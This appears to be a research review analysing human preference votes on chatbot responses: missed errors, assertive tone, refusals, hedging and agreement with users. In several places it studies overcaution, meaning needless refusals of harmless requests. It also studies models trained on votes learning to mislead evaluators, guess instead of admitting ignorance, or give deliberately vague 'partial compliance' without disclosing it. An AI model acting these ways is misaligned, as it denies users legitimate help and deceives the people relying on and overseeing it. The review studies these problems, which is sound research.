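People can miss an error even when they are able to check the answer. Checking the physics answer takes only a school formula, but among participants who saw a confidence indicator, the gap between correct and incorrect answers didn't differ significantly across the three topics. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, only 14 said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 39 said they never do, and the rest said they sometimes do.

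Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) observed this behaviour directly in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could search the web or consult another AI model, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. People still accepted wrong answers. Some always checked while others never did, and this depended mostly on their existing attitudes, such as how much they trusted chatbots, and less on the answer itself.

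Participants earned £0.10 per question answered, which gave them little reason to spend time on research. Arena visitors also have little reason to check answers, since they earn nothing for a careful vote. In both settings, people may miss errors partly because they don't think checking is worth the trouble. That is mild indifference to errors, which is different from knowingly preferring a false answer.

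Li and colleagues' results by scenario fit the same account. People liked fewer severe errors more than any other attribute in exam questions, where a visitor may well know the answer already, and in tasks such as translating or summarising a text, where the source is often in the prompt. Fewer severe errors didn't make their top three for advice, code, or practical writing such as emails and job applications. For code, they put novelty, rich information and length first. A visitor has to run bad code to discover that it doesn't work. These scenarios differ in many other ways, so the pattern is only suggestive.

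### How tone hides errors

So far we have assumed that voters who miss an error split evenly, but they may favor the wrong answer if it is written more convincingly. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested this by having models write responses that varied in assertiveness and complexity. Annotators preferred the more assertive responses, and assertiveness affected how many factual errors they thought a response contained. The researchers also found that overall preference scores reflect many kinds of error but under-represent factual mistakes and inconsistency.

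Asking people to mark errors separately may not correct for the errors that voters miss. If a confident tone influences the marking as well as the vote, the labels will contain the same bias they are supposed to correct.

In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, some participants saw an indicator of the chatbot's confidence. Among them, high confidence raised the accuracy rating from 3.62 to 3.77, and correct answers had the same effect to two decimal places.

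The same preference seems to appear in real votes. An authoritative tone was among the three attributes that Arena voters liked most for both exam questions and practical writing. Li and colleagues defined it as projecting confidence and expertise even if the response isn't fully correct, and their regression controlled for the number of errors. The tone therefore seems to win votes apart from any link with accuracy, although errors that GPT-4-Turbo missed could explain some of the effect.

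Warmth can have a similar effect. Yazan and colleagues assigned each participant either a warm or a neutral chatbot, and those with the warm one agreed with it more often when it was wrong.

People don't always prefer to receive information in the way that helps them most. In *It Matters How You Say It* (2026), Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true, with optional advice in eight styles. Overall, the share of correct judgements rose from 56% to 72% after advice. People's favourite style surrounded the relevant fact with plausible but tangential context. It improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. Step-by-step explanation improved accuracy by about 22 points but ranked only in the middle. The paper is inconsistent about whether step-by-step explanation or a plain statement of the key fact helped most,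 but people ranked neither near the top.

Participants probably couldn't tell which advice worked, even though they learned after every claim whether they had judged it correctly. Each style covered only five claims, so the difference between 10 and 22 points is about half a correct answer. Each claim also appeared with only one style, so some of the difference may come from the claims. The experiment shows that people can prefer advice that leads to less accurate judgments, but it is weak evidence that they don't mind being wrong.

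Participants' reactions to one of the styles hint that people do mind falsehoods, at least blatant ones. That style added deliberate absurdities to the advice, such as a baseball player who played underwater ping-pong. Accuracy rose by about 18 points, but participants didn't rank the style highly, and one complained that the advice contained untrustworthy information.

### Does training make errors harder to notice?

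If voters reward answers that look right, a model trained on their votes could learn to give convincing answers that are wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reported this effect in models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on question answering and programming. After training, human evaluators approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers weren't necessarily more correct. Evaluators also made more mistakes in judging them. On question answering, they labelled more of the wrong answers as correct with complete confidence.

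Wen and colleagues attributed this to flaws in their training reward. When they trained with a better reward, the models were correct more often and misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the result in *Is the Evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" Valid?* They reviewed the code and reported major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. After correcting the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. According to a commenter on a forum post about their re-examination, Wen has defended the setup as realistic.

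The size of the effect under ordinary training is therefore unknown, and the original experiments don't measure it. The mechanism is less controversial. Chandna and colleagues say they don't question that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. Hosking and colleagues' findings about annotators also still hold, because they don't depend on training a model.

### How to check a set of votes

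To measure how much errors count in their own data, analysts need correctness labels that don't come from the judge. A program can check arithmetic and code. For facts, someone has to compare the claims with sources, and they shouldn't see the votes until they finish. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale allowed up to 30 minutes per claim, and at that pace checking everything by hand is rarely practical. A more practical approach is to have a model that isn't one of the judges label all the pairs, then have people check a random sample to estimate how often the labels are wrong.

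The labels should reflect what was true when the person voted. For example, Yazan and colleagues asked which country has the most forest per head, and the correct answer changed from Suriname during their experiment to Guyana soon afterwards. It also helps to record contradictions of the user separately from false statements, so that correcting someone is never counted as an error.

The next step is to mark whether each voter could have verified the answer. They could if the prompt contains everything needed, as with a word limit or a text to summarise, or if the user shows that they already know the answer. They usually couldn't if checking requires an outside source. The analyst can then let the weight on errors differ between the two groups:

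Pr(A wins) = σ(βe + δev + other attributes)

Here e codes severe errors as before, with positive values if response A has fewer, and v is 1 if the voter could check the answer and 0 if not. The weight on errors is β when the voter couldn't check and β + δ when they could. A clearly positive δ suggests that voters mind errors but often miss them. Detecting a rise from 63% to 70% takes about 700 pairs in each group, counting only pairs whose responses differ in their number of severe errors.

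A δ near zero is harder to interpret because voters who could have checked the answers may not have bothered, as in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues. A positive δ could also have other causes, since the two groups contain different questions and different people.

Random assignment solves both problems. The analyst collects new votes on the same pairs and tells a random half of the voters which response is wrong and why, with a source. Suppose the more accurate response wins 63% of the time without this information and 90% with it. If everyone who reads the note understands and believes it, 90% is an estimate of q, and the earlier formula gives the share who noticed the error unaided:

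n = (w − 0.5) / (q − 0.5) = 0.13 / 0.40 ≈ 33%

The estimate of how many voters notice the errors will be too low if the wrong answers are more assertive or better written, because voters who miss the errors will then tend to prefer those answers. For example, if those voters picked the accurate response only 45% of the time, the same results would mean that 40% of all voters had noticed the errors.

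## Measuring the cost of refusals

Voters can spot a refusal more easily than an invented book title, and on Arena refusals win much less often than ordinary answers. Pasch found that ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons. Technical refusals, which cite a lack of ability or information, won 16%, and ethical refusals, which cite moral, legal or safety concerns, won 8%.

People mostly accept these figures but disagree about what they mean. Some users reject a chatbot because it won't write a harmless joke. Others reject it because it won't help with something that could hurt another person, and that person doesn't get to vote on the response.

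### How often refusals win on Arena

Pasch started with 57,477 Arena comparisons and kept the 49,938 in which the user sent only one message. Pasch then searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", which turned up about 6,700 pairs likely to contain a refusal. Pasch labelled 3,500 responses from these pairs by hand, then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to label all the responses the same way.

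The labels distinguish refusals from disclaimers. A refusal can be ethical, as when a chatbot won't explain how to hack a computer, or technical, as when it says it can't look up today's gold price. A response with a disclaimer mentions a concern or a limit but still attempts the task. For example, a chatbot might discourage gambling and then supply the betting formula.

| Response | Share of all responses | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins against an ordinary answer |
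|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Answer with an ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

(Answers that admit a technical limit make up the remaining 5.7%, and the next section covers them.)

Ordinary answers won under 50% of comparisons only because some were ties. Excluding ties, they won 52%, compared with 26% for technical refusals and 14% for ethical refusals.

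Ethical refusals win 28 percentage points less often than ordinary answers, lose 18 points more often and tie 10 points more often. In many of the extra ties, both models probably refused. Pasch doesn't separate "both are bad" votes from other ties, so some ties may reflect annoyance with both models. Refusals do worse against ordinary answers than they do overall because the overall figures include pairs in which both models refused.

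Pasch then ran a regression controlling for which models were competing, the type of response the rival gave, and both responses' length and similarity to the prompt. An ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. The penalty for ethical refusals is larger than the raw 28-point gap, probably because the regression accounts for rivals that also refused.

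The classifier agreed with Pasch's own labels on 88% of the responses set aside for testing. It could still have mistaken some ordinary answers for refusals. But ordinary answers win 36% of the time, so even if they accounted for every win in the ethical refusal group, they would make up less than a quarter of it. Any such mistakes would make refusals look more popular than they are.

### Why ethical refusals lose more votes

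Pasch suggests that users see a technical refusal as a limitation of the system but an ethical one as a judgement of their motives. In *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals and found that they tend to raise the moral stakes, despite their apologetic openings. People may well vote against such refusals because they feel lectured.

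The difference could also come from what the other model can provide. If neither model can look up the gold price, the one that answers has to guess, and the user may realise this. But if one model refuses to write a crude joke, the other can still write it, so a user who votes for an ethical refusal usually gives up a more useful answer. To find out how much the moral tone matters, researchers would have to show users the same request and the same rival answer, and vary only the reason for refusing.

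### When refusals lose fewer votes

Pasch identified sensitive prompts with OpenAI's moderation tool, which screens text for categories such as hate, violence and illegal activity. The tool flagged 30% of the prompts that had received an ethical refusal. On flagged prompts, refusals won 11% of comparisons and lost 43%. On unflagged prompts, they won 7% and lost 55%.

Voters seem more forgiving of refusals when the request is clearly sensitive. However, the rival model is also more likely to refuse a flagged prompt, and these percentages don't adjust for that. Ties were more common on flagged prompts (45% compared with 38%), as we would expect if both models often refused.

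The results for specific kinds of content are less reliable. Refusals won 17% of comparisons on prompts flagged as hate, but there were only 41 of these. Pasch also reports identical results for sexual and violent prompts, and for two categories of illicit activity, which may be a copying error.

Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 points higher. Length made no significant difference for technical refusals. A developer probably couldn't gain the full 9 points by making ethical refusals longer. The estimate is about five times less precise than the one for the length of the competing response, which suggests that refusals vary little in length and that few are a full standard deviation longer than the rest.

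Refusals also won slightly more often when their wording was closer to the user's request. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with a win rate 1.6 points higher for ethical refusals and 2.5 points higher for technical ones. A refusal that mentions the subject of the request would score higher on similarity than "I can't help with that."

These results don't show whether a longer refusal should explain the decision, offer an alternative or apologise at length. Pasch's labels put a refusal that offers legal alternatives in the same group as a flat refusal, so the votes for each can't be compared.

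### Testing different ways to refuse

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of refusal in an experiment. Their 480 American participants each rated eight responses. Every question came with a motive for the participant to act out. For example, a participant might ask how to start a fire without matches, either to prepare for a camping trip or to destroy evidence of a crime.

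Half the participants received full answers when their motive was innocent and some form of refusal when it was harmful. For the other half it was the reverse. The researchers used four forms of refusal:

- A direct refusal declines without giving a reason.
- An explained refusal gives the reason.
- A redirection declines but offers related, safer information.
- Partial compliance gives general information without usable details, and never says that it is holding anything back.

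The table shows the average ratings implied by the researchers' regression, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Response | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 |

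Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and partial compliance raised it by 1.11. The researchers' claim that partial compliance cuts negative perceptions by more than half is based on this difference. Redirection was no more satisfying than an explanation, so offering an alternative may not help much if it isn't what the user wanted.

Participants rated partial compliance the most transparent way to refuse, although it is the only one that conceals the refusal. They probably didn't realise that the chatbot was withholding anything. The success of partial compliance is therefore partly a problem, because a developer who trained a model on these ratings would teach it to give deliberately vague answers without disclosing that it was doing so.

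In an experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by about 3.9 points compared with a full answer when the person's motive was innocent, and by 3.0 when it was harmful. Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that people with harmful motives react worse to a refusal. Their regression has a separate term for whether the response suited the motive, but the motive and the response already determine that. The individual terms therefore can't be interpreted separately and must be added together, which gives the differences reported here.

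People acting out a harmful motive still much preferred to get an answer. This is weak evidence about dangerous requests, because participants were only pretending to have the motive and the questions were harmless, such as how vaccines work or what the benefits of a balanced diet are. The researchers also screened the answers for harmful content. The experiment is therefore best read as a study of needless refusals. Participants rated single responses, so it doesn't show how often people would vote for partial compliance over a full answer.

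### Why the preference reverses in HH-RLHF

Preference datasets differ in whether they penalise refusals. Movva and colleagues found that refusing lowers a response's win rate by 31 points on Arena. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworker data, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowers the win rate by 14 points.

Excluding ties, a change of −31 points means the response that refuses more wins about 35% of the time. A change of −14 means the response that engages wins about 43% of the time, so HH-RLHF contains only a mild preference for refusing.

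The Arena effect is also much smaller than the one in Pasch's data. Pasch's ethical and technical refusals together win about 20% of the time when ties are excluded, which would be −59 points on the scale used by Movva and colleagues. One likely reason is that the measure used by Movva and colleagues covers more than outright refusals. It registers a difference in 16% of Arena pairs, while only 8.8% contain an explicit refusal. They also used later releases of Arena votes and controlled for length.

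The two results from Movva and colleagues don't directly contradict each other. The Arena figure covers refusals of any request, and the HH-RLHF figure covers only refusals of violent or illegal requests, so the same person could dislike refusals in general and still want a chatbot to refuse to help with a burglary. But at least part of the conflict is real. When Movva and colleagues looked at the Arena pairs where their refusal measure was highest, they found that one response usually turned down a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one.

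The instructions probably explain much of this apparent preference for refusals. In the sessions designed to provoke harmful responses, HH-RLHF's workers picked the *more* harmful response. The published data presumably list the other response as the winner, since otherwise engaging with violent requests would appear to win votes. If so, much of the preference comes from people who were identifying the worse response rather than choosing the one they would like to receive.

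The prompts also differ because the people writing them want different things. A worker paid to provoke the model has no use for the burglary instructions they ask for, so they lose nothing if it refuses. An Arena visitor who asks for an explicit story may want to read it, and one who is testing what the models will say may count a refusal as a failure.

Whether people are paid seems to matter less. PRISM's participants were also paid, but they favoured informative answers over refusals and brief acknowledgements by 44 points. They asked their own questions, often about contested topics such as abortion, where refusing withholds information or an opinion and rarely prevents a crime. By contrast, the strongest preference for refusing that Movva and colleagues found was in PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training, where fulfilling a harmful request lowered the win rate by 34 points.

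This pattern fits the idea that people penalise harmful answers mainly when they are asked to judge harm, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the pattern to prove it.

### How refusals affect what people ask

Votes cover only the questions people choose to ask. Someone who expects a refusal may not ask the question, and the votes then leave out part of the downside of refusing.

Kireyev and Vitorino include this decision in their analysis of Arena data. They use a discrete-choice model, which estimates how much people value each option based on what they choose.

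They found that proprietary models give better responses and have larger market shares than open-source models, but refuse more often. These refusals let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, open-source models would lose that advantage and proprietary models could gain market share.

In a model ranking, a win on a risky prompt may therefore reflect a model's willingness to answer more than its quality. The predictions about market share are less certain because Arena visitors pay nothing and don't know which models they are comparing. Real customers choose a product by name and may care about its price or reputation.

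### Needless refusals or harm to others?

Users who vote against refusals may be rightly objecting to a chatbot that didn't do its job, or they may want an answer without considering the people it could harm.

Pasch's data considerably support the first reading. OpenAI's tool didn't flag 70% of the prompts that led to an ethical refusal, and these prompts account for about three-quarters of the losses. They often involved things like lighthearted jokes or cheating in video games. Pasch takes no position on how often models should refuse, but argues that refusing such requests annoys users without necessarily making anyone safer. An unflagged prompt isn't always harmless, though, since the tool covers a limited set of categories and can miss subtler problems.

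Movva and colleagues favour the second reading, at least for the pairs that score highest on their refusal measure. They call these votes misaligned and suggest reversing them before training, which a later section discusses. However, all four of their published examples are requests for fiction. In one, a user wanted a comic interview with a plane crash survivor who seems to have eaten the other passengers. One model refused because of the implied harm, and the user chose the model that wrote the scene. The remaining three examples are sexual or crude and may be worth refusing for other reasons, but it is harder to show that fiction would harm people than that instructions for a crime would.

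The better argument for the second reading is that a vote records only the voter's preference. One of the motives in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues was to recover deleted messages from someone else's phone and expose the owner's private conversations. A user who wanted this would vote for the most detailed instructions, and the phone's owner would have no say. Even on the prompts that OpenAI's tool flagged, refusals lost about four times as often as they won.

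Models also differ in what they refuse. *RefusalBench*, a May 2026 test of 19 models on identical biology prompts, found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. Three models failed to refuse even the 15 prompts included as requests that any model should refuse. With differences this large, some models must be refusing needlessly or others must be answering when they shouldn't, and probably both are happening.

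The aversion to refusals may or may not be a bias, depending partly on how the votes are used. If a developer wants to measure user satisfaction, a vote against a justified refusal is accurate and needs no correction. But a developer who trains a model on the votes is also deciding how it will affect people outside the conversation, and the votes contain no information about them.

More votes of the same kind can't settle which reading is right, because both predict that users will reject refusals. Three other kinds of evidence would help:

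- **The harm in the winning answers.** People other than the voter could assess whether each answer that beat a refusal would help someone hurt others. This is more informative than flagging prompts, since a model can respond safely to an alarming request. If nearly all the winning answers are harmless, the refusals were mostly needless.
- **The views of people who didn't ask.** Researchers could show the same pairs to new voters and ask a random half which response they would want for themselves, and the other half which one a chatbot should give to a stranger. If refusals do much better in the second group, ordinary votes are leaving out other people's interests. These voters may be too cautious, however, because they don't know why the user asked.
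- **Matched prompts.** Researchers could pair requests that a model clearly ought to refuse with similar but harmless ones. Voters who object only to needless refusals should accept a refusal of the first kind and reject one of the second. If they reject both about equally, they probably just want an answer.

### How to read a weight on refusals

A single weight on refusals can mislead because it depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose refusals win 5% of the time on harmless prompts and 30% on dangerous ones. They will win 10% of the time overall if 80% of the refused prompts are harmless, but 25% if only 20% are. Voters in the second case would look more tolerant of refusals, although their preferences are the same as in the first.

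Before estimating how much refusals affect votes, analysts should classify them by whether the reason was ethical or technical, how sensitive the prompt was, and whether the response offered an alternative. Partial compliance needs its own label, because a classifier that looks for phrases like "I can't" will count it as an ordinary answer. It also helps to analyse pairs in which both responses are refusals separately, and to report losses and ties as well as wins. The votes should come from people, because LLM judges are more tolerant of refusals than people are.

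This takes a lot of data. Pasch's nearly 50,000 comparisons contained 796 ethical refusals of flagged prompts. If one in five offered an alternative, there would be about 160 such refusals, and a 10% win rate among them would have a margin of error of about 5 points. A dataset of 5,000 comparisons would have only about 16, too few for a useful estimate. In that case, collecting more votes on sensitive prompts is better than relying on the overall average.

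When users heavily penalize a model for refusing harmless prompts, the developer has a good reason to make it refuse less. An equally heavy penalty for refusing dangerous prompts shows that users wanted an answer, but the developer still has to decide whether the model should give one.

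## Measuring the cost of admitting limits or uncertainty

Arena voters rarely reward a chatbot for admitting what it can't do. Li and colleagues estimated preferences for 16 groups of prompts, made up of 11 scenarios and five overlapping groups, such as prompts in which the user states a view. Admitting limits was one of the three least-liked attributes in every group except exam questions and practical writing. In four scenarios, including unsafe requests and communication (small talk and value judgements), it ranked last of all 29 attributes.

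A low rank doesn't always mean a strong dislike. For advice, everyday tasks and code, admitting limits ranked above having fewer minor errors, which voters were almost indifferent to on average. Voters' dislike of admitted limits was clearest for unsafe requests and communication. GPT-4-Turbo ranked admitting limits in its bottom three in only four of the 16 groups, and these did not include unsafe requests or communication.

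The result for unsafe requests is hard to interpret because "I cannot do that" is usually a refusal in that context. Li and colleagues attribute the result to users wanting every request answered, even an unsafe one. If so, users are reacting to the missing answer, and candour has little to do with it.

The regression controls for length and information but ignores how large the differences in them are, so the weight on admitting limits can still reflect some of the votes lost by giving no information at all.

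### Three kinds of admission

Suppose a user writing a travel leaflet asks when the Colombian town of Cómbita was founded. A chatbot could admit a limit in three ways.

| Kind of admission | Example | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| In place of an answer | "I don't have reliable information about that." | No date |
| Beside an answer | "It was founded in 1586. I can't check the town's records, so confirm this before printing." | A date and a reason to check it |
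| Hedged wording within an answer | "I think it was around 1586." | A date that sounds less certain |

A user who votes against the reply with no date may only have wanted a date, so a vote against either of the other replies is better evidence that the admission itself put the user off.

Hedges also vary in strength. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) gives examples of sentences that five people rated for confidence from 0 to 100. The average rating was 90 for a sentence with "I'm positive", 78 for a plain statement, 55 for "If I recall correctly, it might have been", and 35 for "I cannot confirm". The sentences were about different facts, so the comparison is rough. Still, a labeller that marks everything below a plain statement as "hedged" will put very different messages in the same category.

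### What people penalise in each dataset

Movva and colleagues found several features related to uncertainty. The table shows how each changes a response's win rate after controlling for length.

| Data | What the response does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Frames things cautiously, with disclaimers, hypotheticals or attribution to others | −21 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
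| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 |
| Arena | Claims it can generate images instead of admitting that it can't | −3 |
| PRISM | Asserts a definitive opinion instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 |

The HH-RLHF and PRISM penalties for uncertainty mostly apply to responses that admit uncertainty instead of answering. The Reddit result is closer to a penalty for hedged wording, and the Arena feature for cautious framing probably mixes the two.

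People accept some qualifications, though. Community Alignment's annotators barely minded being told that the right choice depended on their circumstances. PRISM's participants disliked getting uncertainty instead of an answer, but they also disliked definitive opinions. On contested topics, they seem to have wanted the chatbot to give information without taking a side.

The image result is weak evidence that users can prefer a chatbot that admits a limit when a false claim would be easy to catch, since they can see that no picture has appeared. The 3-point effect may well be noise, because only seven of the 22 Arena features had a statistically significant effect and 11 had larger effects than this one.

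These estimates also leave out questions with objectively correct answers, where a chatbot most often has to choose between guessing and admitting that it doesn't know.

In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with hallucinations (answers the model made up), and least satisfied when the chatbot declined to answer. How much people disliked ambiguity (their "need for closure") made no significant difference to this order.

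When the chatbot declined only occasionally, explaining why raised satisfaction with those replies from 1.23 to 1.91, but average satisfaction across all replies was still slightly lower than among people whose chatbot never declined. Declining some questions didn't make people significantly more satisfied with the answers they did get.

There is much less evidence about admissions that accompany an answer. Pasch put answers that admit a technical limit in their own category, which made up 5.7% of Arena responses. Every win on Arena is another response's loss, so wins and losses must balance across all categories. Pasch's figures for the other categories therefore imply that these answers lost about 10 percentage points more often than they won. Because the percentages are rounded, the true gap could be anything from 26 points behind to 7 points ahead. Technical refusals won 16% of comparisons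 and lost 46%. That 30-point gap is worse than the bottom of the range, so providing an answer seems to recover at least some of the lost votes.

### Hedged wording

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of hedging, reports a search of four preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, for phrases that express certainty or doubt. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. If there were equal numbers of chosen and rejected texts, a text that expressed doubt was chosen about 47% of the time.

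The researchers had expected annotators to reward expressions of certainty, but phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in preferred ones (2.72%). In direct comparisons, annotators preferred plain statements to both hedged statements and those that expressed certainty.

This is compatible with the finding that an assertive tone wins votes, because a plain statement already sounds certain. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people difficult questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's reply. Participants chose to rely on the reply about 90% of the time when it opened with either a plain statement or an expression of certainty. When it opened with an expression of doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A hedge that loses a vote may therefore still be useful, because it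 prompts people to check the answer.

The 47% figure doesn't account for accuracy. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models' answers were wrong 64.0% of the time when hedged and 40.2% when unhedged, so some of the annotators may have been rejecting errors rather than hedges. Hedges were still a poor warning of error, because 75.3% of the wrong answers didn't contain one.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoided this problem by keeping the answer the same and adding only "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the wording. They argue that a reward model that can do the task should rank the possibilities in this order:

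correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

In one study, all five reward models tested preferred a direct wrong answer to the same wrong answer with a hedge. When the models chose between correct and incorrect answers, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% if the correct answer was hedged.

One of the five reward models was an older one that Zhou and colleagues had also tested. In their test, it gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. The other four are newer, so the bias has persisted in later reward models. But these scores come from models, and developers' training choices may have added to any bias in the human votes.

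People react to hedges in a similar way. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants could accept or reject an AI partner's messages. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the messages that were wrong, participants accepted 34% of those messages, down from 59%, and their acceptance of correct messages didn't change significantly.

The results were worse when the AI decided for itself where to hedge. Only 69% of the messages it hedged contained errors. When it hedged a correct message, acceptance fell from 87% to 49%, although the paper describes none of the differences for this version as significant. If people vote in the same way, hedged answers could lose votes because people are sensibly avoiding errors or because they are rejecting good answers for how they sound. Analysts can't tell which without knowing whether the hedged answers were correct.

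### When guessing wins

Suppose a chatbot doesn't know the answer to a question, and can either say so or guess. The guess is right with probability c. If it is wrong, the voter notices with probability d. A voter who notices picks the candid reply, and everyone else picks the guess. The guess then wins with probability

G = 1 − (1 − c)d

The table shows the results for a guess that has a 20% chance of being right.

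| Share of wrong guesses that voters notice (d) | How often the guess wins (G) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 92% |
| 30% | 76% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 28% |

A guess that is wrong four times out of five wins most of the votes unless people catch more than 62.5% of wrong guesses. The Arena results for severe errors are compatible with a detection rate as low as 26%, and at that rate it would win 79% of the votes.

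More generally, a guess with probability c of being right wins a majority if c > 1 − 1/(2d), where d is the share of errors that voters notice. If voters notice every error, a guess wins only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. If they notice 60% of errors, it wins when it has more than a 17% chance of being right. If they notice fewer than half, it wins even when it is certain to be wrong. In that case, training a model to win votes would favor guessing over saying that it doesn't know.

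A grading rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives "I don't know" 3 out of 5 and a confident but entirely wrong answer 1. If a correct answer earns the full 5, a guess with probability c of being right scores 1 + 4c on average, so guessing beats admitting ignorance only if c is above 50%. The threshold is the same for voters who notice every error. But to apply the rubric this way, the grader has to know the right answer, and most voters don't.

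Real voters are less consistent than those in the example. Some will notice that a guess is wrong and still prefer it, perhaps because the rest of the response is useful. At a detection rate of 60%, if only 70% of those who notice the error pick the candid reply, the guess in the table wins 66% of the time instead of 52%. However, seeing one model admit ignorance could make a voter suspicious of the other's confident answer, which would raise the detection rate.

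Discarding "both are bad" votes can make guessing look even better. An Arena user who notices that a guess is wrong has no usable answer from either reply and may reject both. If everyone who noticed the error did that, the votes left after discarding would all favour the guess.

### Comparing answers with answers

To measure how much voters penalise an admitted limit itself, rather than a missing answer, analysts should look at pairs in which both responses answer the question and only one states a limit. Suppose responses that admit a limit instead of answering win only a fifth of their pairs. If responses that answer and also state a limit win about half of theirs, voters mainly object to getting no answer. If those responses win only 40%, voters seem to be penalising the admission as well.

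Detecting a drop in win rate from 50% to 45% takes about 780 pairs, excluding ties. Arena probably has enough pairs, since Pasch's category of answers that admit a technical limit contains roughly 5,700 responses. However, some of the responses they were compared with will also have refused or stated a limit. Other kinds of admission may be too rare to measure this way. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models attempted 471 questions that left out necessary context, and only 27 of their answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption first.

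Analysts should separate answers that come with an admitted limit from answers that are only worded with hedges, and check whether each answer is correct. They also need to control for which models are competing, because a model that states a limit may be weaker than its rival and so lose votes for other reasons.

An experiment can remove most of these problems. Researchers could prepare a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, then make a second version of each that adds only a statement of the answer's limits. Each voter would see one of the four versions next to the same rival response. Showing a voter both versions of the same answer would probably exaggerate the statement's effect, because it would be the only visible difference.

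If admitting a limit loses a response votes when its answer is right but gains it votes when the answer is wrong, people are rewarding appropriate candour. If admitting a limit loses about as many votes in both cases, training on those votes would teach a model to hide its doubts whether or not they are justified.

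## Measuring the preference for agreement

When a user states a view, voters tend to prefer the response that agrees with it more. This is only a problem when the user is wrong, and the early estimates didn't separate those cases from the rest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated them and found a preference for agreement that is weak on average, but strong among Arena voters in conversations about moral or personal matters.

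### The first estimates

Li and colleagues studied votes from Arena, where real users judge answers to their own messages. In 388 of the prompts, the user took a stance. In a separate regression on these prompts, supporting that stance ranked first among 29 attributes, ahead of rich information and good formatting. The chart doesn't give exact values, but its scale ends at 65%, so a response that was ahead only on supporting the user would win at most about 65% of the time.

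People cared much less about having their mistakes corrected. In the 401 prompts that contained a mistake or bias, correcting it was the attribute GPT-4-Turbo liked most, but it wasn't among people's top three. For small talk and value judgements, it was among the three attributes people liked least.

However, a "stance" could be just a wish about the task. For the user who wanted a day in Paris with vegan meals and no museums, GPT-4-Turbo recorded two stances, one for each wish. The response that included a museum counted as having "weakly opposed" the user, although it had ignored an instruction rather than disagreed with an opinion. Supporting the user's stance may therefore rank first partly because people like getting what they asked for. The separate attribute for satisfying constraints may account for only some of that effect.

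Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had already found a preference for agreement in data from crowdworkers. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, had GPT-4 compare them on 23 features, and ran the same kind of regression that Li and colleagues later used. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which response the crowdworkers preferred. They also tended to prefer truthful responses.

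Each feature had a small effect, changing a response's chance of winning by at most about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used for training, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

The small effects are partly due to the prior, which was ten times narrower than the one Li and colleagues used. Suppose a regression has only one feature, the two responses differ on it in n pairs, and the response with more of it wins k of them. As long as the result is above 50%, the most probable estimate of its win rate is

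k/n − 1/(bn),

where b is the scale of the prior. With b = 0.01 and 2,000 pairs, the estimate is 5 points too low, so a feature that wins 61% of the time would appear to win 56%. With 10,000 pairs, the estimate is only 1 point too low. The preference for matching the user's beliefs could therefore be larger than it looks if few of the pairs differed on it.

The crowdworkers were only playing users, so they probably invented some of the beliefs in these conversations. People may care less about agreement with an opinion they don't hold.

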